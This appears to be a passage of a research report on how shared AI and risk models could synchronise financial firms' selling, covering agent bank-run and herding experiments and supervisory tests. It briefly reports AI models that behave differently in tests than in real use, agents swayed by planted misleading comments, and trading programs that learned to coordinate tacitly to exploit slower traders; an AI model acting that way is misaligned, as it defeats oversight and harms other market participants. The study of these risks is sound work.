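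They also do not measure how alike the firms' models are. Two banks can rent computers from the same cloud company and run different models on them. If the top three model suppliers had equal shares, two suppliers named at random would be the same one of the three only about 6% of the time. The foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) treats reliance on a small cluster of providers as an operational risk, because a shared service could break down or be attacked. An outage could stop many firms from trading, but it would not by itself make them all sell.

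### How models become alike

**The same foundation model.** Suppose 50 firms use one language model to read news and flag threats to their positions. If it mistakes a routine central bank statement for a sign of trouble, all 50 may get a warning. The warnings would vary, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. But these random differences cancel out across 50 firms, leaving any bias that the model has every time.

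**The same training data.** Models from different makers can still learn from the same material. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in November 2026 that traders who rely on a few AI models with overlapping training data may react alike to the same news, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). The overlap is greatest for crises, because there have been so few. A market risk model can learn from thousands of ordinary days, but every model has the same handful of days like 16 March 2020. The economist Thierry Foucault described another source of overlap in a conference panel transcribed in the Atlanta Fed's *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?* (2026). As algorithms do more of the trading, they also produce more of the market data that other algorithms learn from.

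Firms' risk models can be alike because they come from the same vendor, a problem older than AI. Cecchetti and colleagues cite estimates that four companies have more than half of the market for financial risk management systems. When a vendor changes its model, the risk estimates of all its customers change at once, much as they do with a new version of SIMM.

**The same objective.** A machine-learning model adjusts itself to minimise a cost that its designers choose. To teach a model to estimate 99% value-at-risk, they can use the following cost, where *L* is the loss that occurred and *x* is the model's estimate:

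cost = 0.99 × (*L* − *x*) if *L* is larger than *x*, and 0.01 × (*x* − *L*) otherwise.

Each dollar by which the forecast *x* falls short of the loss carries 99 times the penalty of a dollar of excess, so the average penalty is lowest when *x* equals the true 99% value-at-risk. Given the same inputs, two models with quite different designs will therefore move towards the same number as they improve.

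Before a firm uses a risk model, its own validators, and sometimes its regulator, test it. If every firm's models face the same test, the models that pass will have something in common. In the Bank of England economists' tests, the fast volatility-scaling model passed a backtest that two slower models failed. Testing only whether a model covers losses therefore favours models that react quickly, which strengthen the feedback loop.

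These channels can lead firms' models to the same mistake, such as the misread statement, or to the same correct answer. Firms with perfect risk models would all detect a real rise in risk on the same day, and those without spare cash would all sell.

### Why a better model can be worse for everyone

Dependence by many decision-makers on the same model is called a monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop. The usual worry is that one shock could make them all fail at once, as one disease could destroy a whole harvest. In *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (2021), the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that a monoculture can do harm even without such a shock.

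In their model, two firms hire from the same pool of candidates. Each can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with an algorithm that both firms share. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator, so each firm does better by using it, whatever the other does. Yet the two hires together can be worse than if both firms had used their own evaluators. If the algorithm wrongly ranks a strong candidate near the bottom, neither firm hires that person, but two separate evaluators are unlikely to make the same mistake. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes the result as shared rules that look best to each decision-maker but lead to correlated failures.

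Risk models differ from hiring because firms do not compete for a single candidate. The harm comes from the total amount that they sell, which depends on the average of their errors. Suppose *N* firms have equally accurate models. Let *v* be the variance of one model's error, meaning its estimate of risk minus the true risk, and let *c* be the correlation between the errors of any two models. The variance of a sum is the sum of the *N* variances and the *N*(*N* − 1) covariances, each of which is *cv*. Dividing by *N*² gives

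variance of the average error = *v* × (*c* + (1 − *c*)/*N*).

The second term shrinks as more firms join, but the first does not. The table applies the formula to ten firms and assumes normally distributed errors. Its last column gives the chance that the ten firms on average overestimate risk by more than the standard deviation of a single model's error.

| Correlation *c* | Standard deviation of the average error (one model = 1) | Equivalent number of independent models | Chance of a large shared overestimate |
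|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 10 | 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 0.61 | 2.7 | 5% |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 1.6 | 11% |
| 0.8 | 0.91 | 1.2 | 13% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 16% |

With 100 firms instead of ten, the figure falls from 0.32 to 0.10 for *c* = 0, but only from 0.80 to 0.78 for *c* = 0.6.

In the worked example from earlier sections, volatility is 1% a day and selling 1% of the position lowers the price by 0.1%. Suppose ten firms hold equal shares of that position, and each model's error has a standard deviation of 20% of true volatility. A firm sells 1% of its holding for every 1% by which its model overestimates risk, and buys if the model underestimates it. On a day when the average error is one standard deviation too high, firms with independent models sell a net 6% of the position and the price falls by 0.6%. This is less than the volatility estimate, so the loop stops. With *c* = 0.6, the firms sell 16% and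 the price falls by 1.6%. This is more than the estimate of 1.16%, so the next estimate rises again, and the models' error has started a spiral of selling.

The formula also shows when sharing a model is a good idea. Suppose a vendor offers a model with half the error variance of the firms' own, so each firm has good reason to buy it. If the ten firms' own models were independent, switching would raise the variance of their average error from 0.1*v* to 0.5*v*. But if their models were already correlated at 0.6, switching would lower it from 0.64*v* to 0.5*v*, and the market would benefit too. At a correlation of about 0.44, switching would leave the variance unchanged. Whether a shared AI model would make markets more fragile therefore depends on how alike the firms' separate models would have been, and in March 2020 the outputs of the clearing houses' quite different models already rose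 together.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

Researchers have measured the correlation for language models, though on general questions and not on estimates of market risk.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares three models from competing companies, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, on 568 questions about whether an event would happen. The errors of each pair of models had a correlation of 0.74 to 0.82. Possible reasons include overlapping internet data, similar methods of training on human feedback and similar designs. If errors in risk estimates were as strongly correlated, a firm that averaged three such models, as some practitioners recommend, would have a typical error only about 8% smaller than if it used one.

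The figure probably overstates how far the models share mistakes, because the study defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 0 or 1. Suppose an event has a 50% chance, and three forecasters each estimate that chance with independent slips of about 20 percentage points. Their errors would have a correlation of 0.86, even with no copying or shared bias, because the outcome would push all three errors in the same direction. The training data for some of the models may also have included the answers to a few questions, which would make the models look more alike.

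*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that claiming models agree too much requires a baseline for how much they should agree. Two independent models that each answer 80% of questions correctly would both be right or both wrong on 68% of questions. If half the questions are easy enough that both models always get them right, and each model independently gets 60% of the hard ones right, their accuracy is still 80%, but they match on 76% of questions. The extra agreement comes entirely from differences in the questions' difficulty.

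*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) partly avoids the problem by looking only at questions that both models got wrong. On one set of test questions, pairs of models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking at random among the three wrong answers would match a third of the time. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, which explains part of the gap. Models from the same company or with the same design had more errors in common. Larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies, so better models may not make more independent mistakes.

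If an event is so unusual that every model misjudges it, firms will sell together even if their models have nothing in common. The effect on the market is much the same as when the models share a bias, but switching to another supplier would help only with the shared bias.

### Why similarity could matter most in a crisis

Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann have made the most developed argument that AI could worsen crises. Their argument starts with the kind of risk AI handles well. Cecchetti and colleagues quote an earlier paper by Danielsson and co-authors that calls AI "well suited for measuring and managing exogenous risk", meaning risk from outside the market, where data are plentiful and the aim is clear. Crises, by contrast, are rare, and each one differs from the last. They also arise from how other firms react, which is hard to learn from past prices.

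Danielsson and Uthemann argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Crises* (2024) that AI could calm or destabilise markets, depending on the severity of the shock and the objectives firms have given the AI. After a small shock, the best response is often to buy what others are selling, which AI would do quickly, but after a large one, the best way to survive may be to sell first.

An example with invented numbers shows why the switch could be abrupt. A firm that sells now loses $2. If it waits, it loses $20 if the others sell and nothing if they don't. It should sell as soon as it thinks the chance of the others selling is above 10%. Firms with different models will cross that threshold at different times, if at all, and the ones that wait can absorb some of the sales. Firms whose models give nearly the same estimate will cross it together, and each will be right to sell because the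 others are selling. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI's speed to make such crises more intense than past ones.

The ESRB's committee ranked the similarity of models third among the features of AI that could add to systemic risk, behind the difficulty of monitoring AI and the concentration of its suppliers. Cecchetti and colleagues judged that this similarity adds to four of the five main sources of systemic risk, including leverage, but they did not estimate by how much. They also stressed that the problem is familiar, since risk managers have long read the same textbooks and followed the same best practice. AI would make this existing herding worse. They added that firms could react abruptly on discovering that a model they all use is faulty. That discovery could thus trigger a rush to safety, in addition to any rush caused by the model's estimates.

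Barr raised a similar possibility, that a shared flaw or manipulated inputs could disrupt markets more broadly, though he said that generative AI was not yet widely used for autonomous trading. Concerns about AI in finance often focus on other risks. According to Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026), 87% of the people the Federal Reserve surveyed for its latest stability report named AI as a salient risk, but they pointed to cyberattacks, the financing of AI companies and a possible fall in those companies' shares.

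People still make most decisions, but this is only partly reassuring. Cecchetti and colleagues cite an experiment by Klingbeil and co-authors (2024) in which people followed advice they knew came from AI, even when it conflicted with other information and with their own interests. If traders at 50 firms each approve the same recommendation, the effect on prices is the same as if no human had been involved, apart from the delay.

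The models' shared bias may also point the other way. Paul Kedrosky, an investor and researcher on the same panel as Foucault, said his team had tested language models on seven disguised versions of historical financial crises. The models tended to underestimate the danger in the crises and overestimate it in trivial events. He called the work purely experimental. If the result holds, firms would get too many warnings in calm markets and too few at the start of a crisis, and would then have more to sell once the danger was obvious.

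### The case for more variety

Foucault doubted that AI would necessarily make investors more alike, because people who use the same algorithm can get different signals if they start from different data. He is studying an online marketplace that offers more than 4,000 data sets of very different types. His argument is strongest for credit risk, because a bank's records of its own borrowers are private, and weaker for market risk, where the main input is public price history. He also said it holds only if funds don't all choose the same data, and in 2007 they largely did.

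Firms can also adapt a common model to their own purposes, for example by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on their own material. Robinson reports that the hedge funds D. E. Shaw and Point72 have been hiring people to put their investment know-how into AI, and that Bridgewater trains AI to think like an investor. If such adaptation lowered the correlation between ten firms' errors from 0.6 to 0.3, the standard deviation of their average error would fall from 0.80 to 0.61 of a single model's, but it is unclear whether it would have that effect. *Monoculture Robust Learning* notes that many different models can be about equally accurate, so variety is possible in principle, but that standard training often fails to produce it without deliberate effort by developers. Firms pay for fine-tuning to improve their returns, so variety across the market is at most a by-product.

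Firms with identical risk estimates may still act differently because their mandates differ. A hedge fund close to its risk limit has to sell when measured risk rises. A pension fund that has borrowed nothing can keep its assets, and may buy more if the price looks low. In the two-firm example, too, a reserve helped far more than a different model. Different mandates stop providing this protection when AI has already pushed different kinds of firm into the same positions, or when the firms that could buy have tied up their cash.

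The most attractive argument for AI is that better forecasts would let firms adjust earlier and in smaller steps. In the worked example, the firm sells 24% of its position at once and lowers the price by 2.4%. With ten trading days' notice from a better forecast, it could have sold 2.4% of the position a day. Each sale would have lowered the price by 0.24%, far less than the usual daily move, and buyers would have had time to arrive. The firm might not have needed to sell at all, because ten days is often long enough to arrange a credit line.

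Early warning works best when risk builds up gradually, as it did in European gas during the summer of 2022. A model that learns from past prices is unlikely to give ten days' notice of an invasion or a surprise budget. Early warnings can also cause a race to sell. If every firm receives the same forecast on the same morning, each would rather sell that day than spread its sales over ten days and sell after the others. Traders who expected the portfolio insurers to sell in October 1987 sold before them.

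## What experiments with AI agents show about acting in step

Researchers have begun to test whether AI agents would all sell or withdraw at the same time. They give the agents simulated money and let them make the decisions themselves instead of advising a person. Some agents pulled their money out of a sound fund, while others refused to follow a crowd even when following would have been profitable. Their behavior depends heavily on how they learn and what they can see.

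### Runs on a fund and a bank

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, put 30 AI investors into a simulated mutual fund with 20 passive investors who never leave. Each AI investor can redeem its share now and get 1 back, or stay. The fund has to sell assets worth 1.25 for every 1 it pays out, so each departure makes staying less attractive. If *W* investors redeem, each one who stays gets

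2*θ* × (50 − 1.25*W*) / (50 − *W*),

where *θ*, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the fund's investments. If nobody redeems, staying is better whenever *θ* is above 0.5. If the other 29 all redeem, staying is better only when *θ* is above about 0.76. Between those values, the right choice depends on what the others do, much as it does for a firm wondering whether to sell before its rivals.

The experiment compared investors trained by Q-learning with investors run by a language model. Q-learning, a method already common in algorithmic trading, estimates the payoff of each action in each situation and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. After every round, it moves its estimate for the chosen action towards the payoff it received. It occasionally tries a random action in case that turns out to be better. Anand and colleagues trained the Q-learning investors over 500,000 rounds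 and repeated the training 25 times. The other investors were 30 separate copies of R1, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that writes out its reasoning. Each copy read the same description of the fund and made one decision, with no practice. The researchers ran this version three times.

The Q-learning investors all redeemed when *θ* was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was higher. At that threshold, staying would break even if every other investor had a 50% chance of redeeming. The R1 copies agreed when the best choice did not depend on the other investors, but split when it did, even though they had all read the same prompt and the researchers had set the model's randomness to zero. At *θ* = 0.55, some stayed because they expected everyone to see that staying together would earn the most. Others redeemed because they gave the rest a 50:50 chance of leaving or planned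 for the worst case.

Anand and colleagues then made *θ* the probability that the fund would pay out at all. The average payoff did not change, so under the theory no investor should have behaved differently. The R1 copies calculated the average payoff and acted as before. But the Q-learning investors redeemed even when staying invested was the better choice regardless of what the others did.

Anand and colleagues explain this with the "hot stove effect", named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one. Take *θ* = 0.8 and suppose that nobody redeems. Staying then pays 2 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise, an average of 1.6. Each zero cuts the investor's estimate by a tenth, so five zeros in a row take it from 1.6 to 0.94, below the 1 that redeeming pays. The chance of five in a row is only 1 in 3,125, but it is almost bound to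 happen over many thousands of rounds. The investor then redeems and rarely tries staying again, so it has little chance to learn that it was unlucky. A risk model that learns from its own losses could also cut positions too early, because it would get little data on what happens when the firm holds on.

The outcome changed in another version of the experiment, where each investor received its own reading of *θ*, up to 0.05 too high or too low. Q-learning investors still redeemed more than theory predicts, but some now stayed when *θ* was in the middle range, so there was no complete run. The R1 copies all expected the others to redeem below some cut-off, and they followed the theory closely. At *θ* = 0.55, 16 redeemed and 14 stayed because their readings differed.

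In a short summary for the ECB, *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) describe language models as less prone to runs but varied and unpredictable. That description may be too favorable, because when Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) had seven models play multi-round games in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, most games ended badly.

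In one game, 15 AI agents acted as depositors and decided in each of 12 rounds whether to withdraw their money from a bank. In another, eight agents acted as lenders whose loans fell due at different times and decided whether to renew them, a choice similar to the one repo lenders face. All the agents in a game were copies of one model. They could not talk or see each other's choices. They saw only the state of the bank or borrower, one round late. Each of the seven models played each game five times. The bank failed in 27 of 35 games and the borrower defaulted in 29 of 35, although both would have survived if no agent had withdrawn or refused to renew.

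The models differed greatly, and the differences changed from one experiment to the other. In the deposit experiment, the bank failed every time with four of the seven models, including Claude Sonnet, and survived every time with DeepSeek's model. In the lending experiment, DeepSeek's model caused the borrower to fail in all five games, while Claude Sonnet did so in only two. A firm could not have learned much about how a model would treat loans from how it treated deposits.

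The failure rates should not be read as forecasts, because Fu and colleagues set the games near the point where the bank could either survive or fail. The design also adds to withdrawals, because agents reported a probability of withdrawing and the computer then drew the action at random. If withdrawals are final, a depositor who reports only 10% in each of 12 rounds has a 72% chance of leaving at some point, so even agents that report low probabilities can bring down the bank. The average reported probability also rose towards 53% as the bank weakened, a small-scale example of the feedback loop.

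Binding promises reduced bank failures. When depositors could form a coalition whose members had to give notice before leaving, the share of banks that failed fell from 77% to 26%. Early commitment also seemed to help. Across the games with some form of commitment, 82% succeeded when agents had committed more than 45% of the funds within three rounds, compared with 37% when they had committed 10% or less. Part of that gap may exist because more trusting models would both commit early and withdraw less.

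### Following the crowd

Economists use "herding" narrowly, to mean investors setting aside their own information and copying others. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) tested whether language models herd by repeating a 2009 experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino ran with 32 finance professionals in London.

Traders trade an asset that turns out to be worth either 0 or 100. Each gets a private signal, white for good news or blue for bad, that is right 70% of the time. They see the price and all earlier trades, and say what they would do for each signal. A computer then picks one of them to trade, and a market maker adjusts the price. Hansen and Lee replaced the professionals with 32 AI agents and ran the experiment with four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Nova Pro. The experiment had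 four sessions of eight rounds.

In the version where herding can be profitable, the market maker doubts that there is any news, so it moves the price too slowly. After several purchases, even a trader with a bad signal can expect to profit by buying. The AI agents faced this situation in 37% of their decisions and never herded. They traded on their own signal 97% of the time, compared with 51% for the professionals.

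The agents avoided herding by making a mistake. In one round, earlier traders had bought four times and sold once, and the price stood at 62. Claude 3.7 valued the asset at 70 on a good signal and 30 on a bad one, which ignores the earlier trades. Counting them gives 96 and 83, so the right move was to buy on either signal. Hansen and Lee (2026) also report that the agents herded in 47% of decisions when the prompt told them when herding would be profitable. A firm that adopts AI for trading will presumably try to correct mistakes like this one, which would teach the AI to herd.

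Trivial changes, such as swapping the colours of the signals, also affected the agents' decisions. When green stood for good news and red for bad, the agents followed their signals 98.5% of the time. With the colours swapped, that fell to 51%, and in a quarter of decisions the agents bought on bad news or sold on good news.

Agents can show little herding in this sense and still behave alike. When herding could be profitable, three of the four models bought on good news and sold on bad news in every decision, so any two agents using one of those models would always make the same trade on the same signal. Their trades differed because the experimenters gave them different signals. A jump in market volatility, by contrast, gives every firm the same signal at once. Hansen and Lee say that they are not modelling a realistic market, and they leave the effects of a shared model for others to study.

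### Shared models and shared information

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 64 market situations that differed in the gap between price and true value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' opinions. They subtracted the part of each model's trades that the gap explained, then measured how closely the remainders matched across models.

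The remainders had an average correlation of about 0.5. By the formula in the previous section, the average of ten such models would have a standard deviation 0.73 times that of a single model, compared with 0.32 times if the models were independent. More capable models were more alike. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference, although it did in the earlier study of wrong answers to test questions. If this holds for risk decisions, buying from different suppliers protects the market less than one might hope.

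The evidence is thin, though. Seven models give only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the statistical tests look stronger than they are. The method would also count sensible reactions as shared quirks, such as two competent traders both becoming more careful when volatility rises.

Ross and colleagues then built markets with a single asset whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. In each market, agents running the same language model traded alongside programs that traded at random. As the agents' share of traders grew, the price followed the true value more closely, and this held for all three models they tried. Agents that act alike can make prices more accurate if they are right about the asset's value.

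The result reversed when misleading comments pushed the agents toward the same error. In every round, each agent read eight comments, all claiming that the fair value on its screen was 25–30% too high. In markets with only language-model traders, the average gap between price and true value was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. The share of Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders that moved the price in the right direction fell from 100% with neutral comments to 42% with the misleading ones.

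Unlike a bad news cycle, these comments told the agents to trade on the lower value, so the test measured obedience as well as judgement. The researchers ran each condition only three times. The agents in each market all used the same language model, so the experiment cannot show whether a mix of models would have resisted the comments better.

*Machine Spirits* (2026) warns that markets with language-model traders could behave in many different ways, which makes it difficult to know whether a bubble will form. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found large differences between model families in a simple auction, where language models settled on the competitive price less reliably than people do. Even if a mixture of models prevented a joint rush to sell, it might not make prices stable. Song's *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets*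 studies agents that look up documents before deciding, and links herding to overlap in what they look up.

Agents can also coordinate in ways that harm slower traders. Luohan Academy's *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* describes trading programs that learned, without communicating, to push prices away from their true value and profit from people who buy after rises and sell after falls. A firm whose risk model makes it sell into a falling market is trading like those people.

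### What drove the results

The experiments changed different things, so they are easier to compare by cause:

| What differed | Evidence | Effect on acting in step |
|---|---|---|
| Way of learning | Anand and colleagues | Q-learning investors all redeemed together, while R1 copies split |
| Prompt | Hansen and Lee | Herding went from none to 47% of decisions |
| Which model all agents share | Fu and colleagues | Between none and all of five banks failed |
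| Information | Ross and colleagues | Shared false comments turned a stabilising model into a harmful one |
| Memory | No direct test | Unknown |

Information is the best-supported cause of acting in step, because Anand and colleagues and Ross and colleagues each changed what agents saw while keeping the agents the same. The effect of how agents learn is harder to determine, because the Q-learning investors had half a million rounds of experience, including many losses, and the language models had none. A language model given a file of its firm's past losses might act just as cautiously as those investors. Hansen and Lee gave each agent a record of its own earlier decisions, but they did not compare these agents with agents that had no record.

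The effect of sharing a model varied. Thirty copies of R1 gave conflicting answers about a fund, and in Fu and colleagues' bank game the result depended on which model the 15 depositors shared. Sharing a model does seem to reliably make the outcome depend on that model's particular tendencies.

How strongly agents respond to each other could matter as much as any of these. Nagaraj and Lee (2026) model this mathematically in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. Sales build up as they do in the margin and loss spirals. If each firm adds 60% of the others' average sale to its own, they all sell 2.5 times as much as they would have alone, though these numbers are only illustrative. Nagaraj and Lee also point out that if agents defer to each other more under stress, they will start to move together even without a common shock. Hansen and Lee's agents ignored each other's trades unless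 the prompt told them otherwise. This suggests almost no such response in a calm laboratory setting, but doesn't show how agents would respond in a crisis.

### From the laboratory to real firms

The largest difference between these agents and real firms is that the agents faced no margin calls. They had no value-at-risk limit and no clearing house to pay within the hour. The experiments therefore left out forced selling, which causes most of the damage in the worked example, and may understate how closely firms would move together in a crisis.

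Other features of the experiments, by contrast, tend to make agents act more alike than real firms would. In most of the experiments, agents began with identical holdings, goals and instructions. Real firms own different things, and some profit when others lose. Ross and colleagues mention in an appendix that identical starting portfolios were a main source of similar behaviour in their market, because agents reached their cash or stock limits at about the same time and reacted alike, whichever model they used. Some of the similarity that such studies attribute to AI may therefore come from these limits.

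Language models may also recognise the exercise. When the fund's investors received private readings of *θ*, many R1 copies named the branch of game theory that the problem comes from and gave the textbook solution. Anand and colleagues got similar results after they removed the financial story from the prompt, so R1 wasn't recognising the problem from the story. In a real crisis the payoffs aren't written out, and without them R1 may not act as steadily as it did in the fund game.

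The experiments also used older models. Developers have since replaced the models in Hansen and Lee's study several times, and the R1 version in the fund experiment dates from May 2025. If Ross and colleagues are right that more capable models behave more alike, newer models would act in step more than these results suggest. They might also herd by using the trading history that Hansen and Lee's agents overlooked.

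All the agents described above acted without anyone's approval. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly (Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*). A risk manager who had to sign off each sale would slow the selling and might refuse some sales. But an intraday margin call leaves little time for review, so approval may become a formality.

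The closest experiment to a test of a cash decision is SUERF's *From prompts to payments*, in which an AI agent managed a bank's cash in a simulated payment system. The agent held on to cash in sensible ways and passed suspicious instructions to a human. This is encouraging for a single bank on an ordinary day, but it does not show what happens if every bank's agent holds on to cash at once.

### Project Logos and the missing experiment

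On 4 June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) announced *Project Logos* (2026), a test it is building with the Bank of England and the German Bundesbank. It will simulate a market in which language models manage portfolios, and compare their choices with those of managers who follow fixed rules. The plan includes looking for what makes the agents' decisions alike, and the project's poster lists amplification "under stress and uncertainty" among the things to examine. Breeden said the aim is to learn which aspects of an agent's design could drive herding. BIS describes the project as ongoing and has not yet published results.

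As announced, the project concerns how managers divide money between assets. No published experiment seems to have covered the loop that worries regulators most, in which AI agents with borrowed positions manage risk limits or meet margin calls while volatility feeds back into the next day's margin requirement. A researcher could test this by giving ten agents the same leveraged position, raising margin with the moving-average formula from the worked example, and starting with a 5% fall in price.

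The experiment would need to change one thing at a time. It could compare ten copies of one model with ten different models. Each group could play with no spare cash and again with a reserve of 31%, the amount that let the firm in the worked example meet its first call without selling. Agents could all get the same news in some runs and different news in others. If the ten copies sold no more than the ten different models, there would be much less reason to worry about monoculture, at least for margin calls. If reserves changed the outcome far more than the choice of model did, as the two-firm example suggests, supervisors would do better to monitor how much cash firms hold than which suppliers they use.

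Human approval would be the hardest part to reproduce in an experiment. Researchers could recruit risk managers, show them the agents' recommendations and give them 30 minutes to accept or refuse, the time Eurex allows for an intraday margin call. But the managers would know that no real money was at stake, so they would probably be calmer than on a day like 16 March 2020.

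## How synchronised responses could be detected

Simulated markets can suggest what to look for, but only supervisors, who can demand data from firms, could find out whether real firms would respond in the same way at the same time. They could check before a crisis whether many firms would sell assets or hoard cash together, or watch for this behaviour during one. An early check leaves time to act but depends on assumptions about how firms would behave. Data from a crisis show what firms did, though rarely why, and may arrive too late to help.

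### Inventories of models and holdings

The simplest early check is a list of the models each firm uses. Besides the supplier's name, a supervisor would need to know each model's version, its main data sources, the date of its last update, the decision it informs and whether a person approves that decision. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) proposes that firms disclose their common data and model dependencies to supervisors, who, unlike any single firm, can see across institutions.

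Such a list would show how many firms a fault at one supplier would hit, but it would be a poor guide to how much they would sell. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulated a market in which AI agents manage many clients' savings using models from a few providers. However many clients there are, their agents' opinions vary only as much as those of a small number of independent investors:

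effective number = 1 / [(1 − *h*) × (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*) × *H*)].

*H* is the sum of the providers' squared market shares, *ρ* is the share of a model's opinion that is common to all providers, and *h* is the share that comes from the client's own circumstances. One provider had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, which gives *H* = 0.66. With *ρ* = 0.48 and *h* = 0.4, the effective number is 2.0. Splitting the market evenly among very many providers would raise it only to 3.5, because much of each model's opinion would still be common to all of them.

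When something went wrong at one provider, the damage was about 5.7 times as large in a concentrated market as in a diversified one. But concentration did not increase selling across the whole market, because the agents' opinions mostly moved money from one share to another. Market-wide selling came from automatic rules that cut risk when volatility or losses rose.

Kohli then compared possible warning signs across 240 simulated economies. An index built from the agents' total trading, market returns and an estimate of price impact explained 56% of the variation in extreme selling in data held back from fitting. The correlation of the agents' opinions explained 12%, and provider concentration explained none of it. Kohli wrote the selling rules, and the simulated clients did not borrow, so the ranking might change in a market with margin calls. The ranking agrees with the two-firm example,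 where giving the firms different models hardly reduced their selling. An inventory should therefore list firms' volatility limits, loss limits and lookback periods as well as their suppliers.

Supervisors can also measure how far firms' holdings overlap. One simple measure takes the smaller of two firms' portfolio weights in each asset and adds these up. If one fund has 60% in gilts and 40% in corporate bonds, and another has 50% in gilts and 50% in shares, the overlap is 50%. Short positions need a minus sign, since a firm that has sold short will buy when the others sell.

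The measure is more informative if it also takes trading volume into account. According to the Bank of England (2024), about £1 billion of investment-grade sterling corporate bonds changed hands on a typical day in 2023, compared with about £12 billion of long-dated gilts at the time of the 2022 crisis. If several funds jointly hold £6 billion that they might have to sell, their holdings equal about six days of trading in the corporate bonds but about half a day in the gilts.

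Firms can also overlap in their funding. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) shows that hedge funds and liability-driven funds both borrow heavily against medium-maturity gilts. If a shock hits only one group, the other may be able to buy the gilts it sells, but if lenders tighten terms for both, they may sell together.

However, the similarity of firms' positions in calm markets can be a poor guide to their risk of losing heavily together under stress. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* simulated firms that trained trading agents on overlapping data. The correlation between their positions was about the same in calm and stressed markets, but their risk of losing heavily together rose from 39.2% to 79.3% under stress. This happened because a common stress signal overwhelmed the small differences between the agents.

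### The common-portfolio test

Supervisors can find out how models react to stress without waiting for a crisis:

1. The supervisor defines a few portfolios, such as gilts bought with borrowed money, and writes a scenario with prices and news for each day.
2. Every firm enters the same portfolios into its own model, with its usual settings, and leaves them unchanged.
3. For each day, the firm reports the model's risk estimate and any action it would trigger, such as a margin increase or a sale.
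4. The supervisor compares the direction, size and timing of the responses.

Because the portfolios are identical, any difference in the results must come from the models or their settings. In the earlier worked example, a 5% fall in price raised margin by 56%, 31% or 11%, depending on how quickly the model discounted old data. If every firm could absorb an increase of at most 25%, firms using the two faster models would sell on the same day and firms using the slowest would not.

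Bank supervisors have compared banks' risk models on identical portfolios for more than a decade. In the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013), 17 large banks calculated risk on the same invented portfolios. For the two most diversified portfolios, the standard deviation of the implied capital requirements was between 24% and 30% of the mean. About a third of the variation in value-at-risk disappeared when the Committee gave every bank the same data period, the same method of scaling up to ten days and the same way of calculating the percentile.

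The European Banking Authority (EBA) repeats the test regularly for EU banks that use their own market risk models. The EBA's *Results from the 2025 Market Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026) covers 43 banks in 13 countries. They entered the positions on 30 January 2025, did not manage them afterwards, and calculated a ten-day 99% value-at-risk every day. The EBA measures disagreement by the interquartile dispersion,

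(*Q3* − *Q1*) / (*Q3* + *Q1*),

where a quarter of banks report less than *Q1* and a quarter report more than *Q3*. The average was 14% for value-at-risk. If the bank at *Q1* reports a risk of €10 million, the one at *Q3* reports €13.3 million. For stressed value-at-risk, which uses data from a past crisis, dispersion was 27%, partly because banks may choose different crisis periods.

These exercises measure how far apart the banks' estimates are on a given day, but synchrony depends on how the estimates change. Suppose three banks put the risk of a portfolio at €10 million, €14 million and €20 million, and a shock raises all three estimates by half overnight. The dispersion stays the same, but all three banks may hit their limits the next morning. Dispersion can even increase while estimates are generally rising. In the 2021 exercise, value-at-risk dispersion rose to 27%, which the EBA linked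 to the Covid turmoil that had generally pushed the estimates up and magnified the differences between them.

The EBA already has daily figures, so it could compare day-to-day changes with little extra work. But its portfolios are exposed only to the market moves that occur during the exercise, so a test for synchronised responses would need a hypothetical stress scenario.

Benchmarking would also need a different goal to detect synchrony. The EBA uses it to find "undue variability" and promote best practice, so the outliers have to explain themselves. A supervisor looking for synchrony would also have to question the banks whose results cluster in the middle. In a 2013 report, the Basel Committee wrote that some diversity in modelling was desirable because identical models could make the system less stable, but it still recommended narrowing banks' choices. Dispersion in value-at-risk has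 since fallen from its 2021 level to 14%, though calmer markets and clearer instructions may explain much of the fall.

Ross and colleagues call for audits of how a whole population of AI models behaves, in addition to tests of each model. With some changes, a common-portfolio test could serve as such an audit. Because language models' answers vary between runs, each firm would have to run the test many times. The models' training data may also include accounts of March 2020, which is another reason to use invented scenarios. Breeden cited evidence that some AI models behave differently in tests than in real use, and no scenario can fully rule that out.

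The choice of scenarios also affects whether models appear synchronised. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* shows that a finding of excess agreement depends on which models and questions are compared. Almost any sensible risk model will react to a 12% fall in share prices, so agreement there is weak evidence of a shared bias. The evidence is much stronger if 40 out of 50 models recommend selling after an ambiguous central bank statement.

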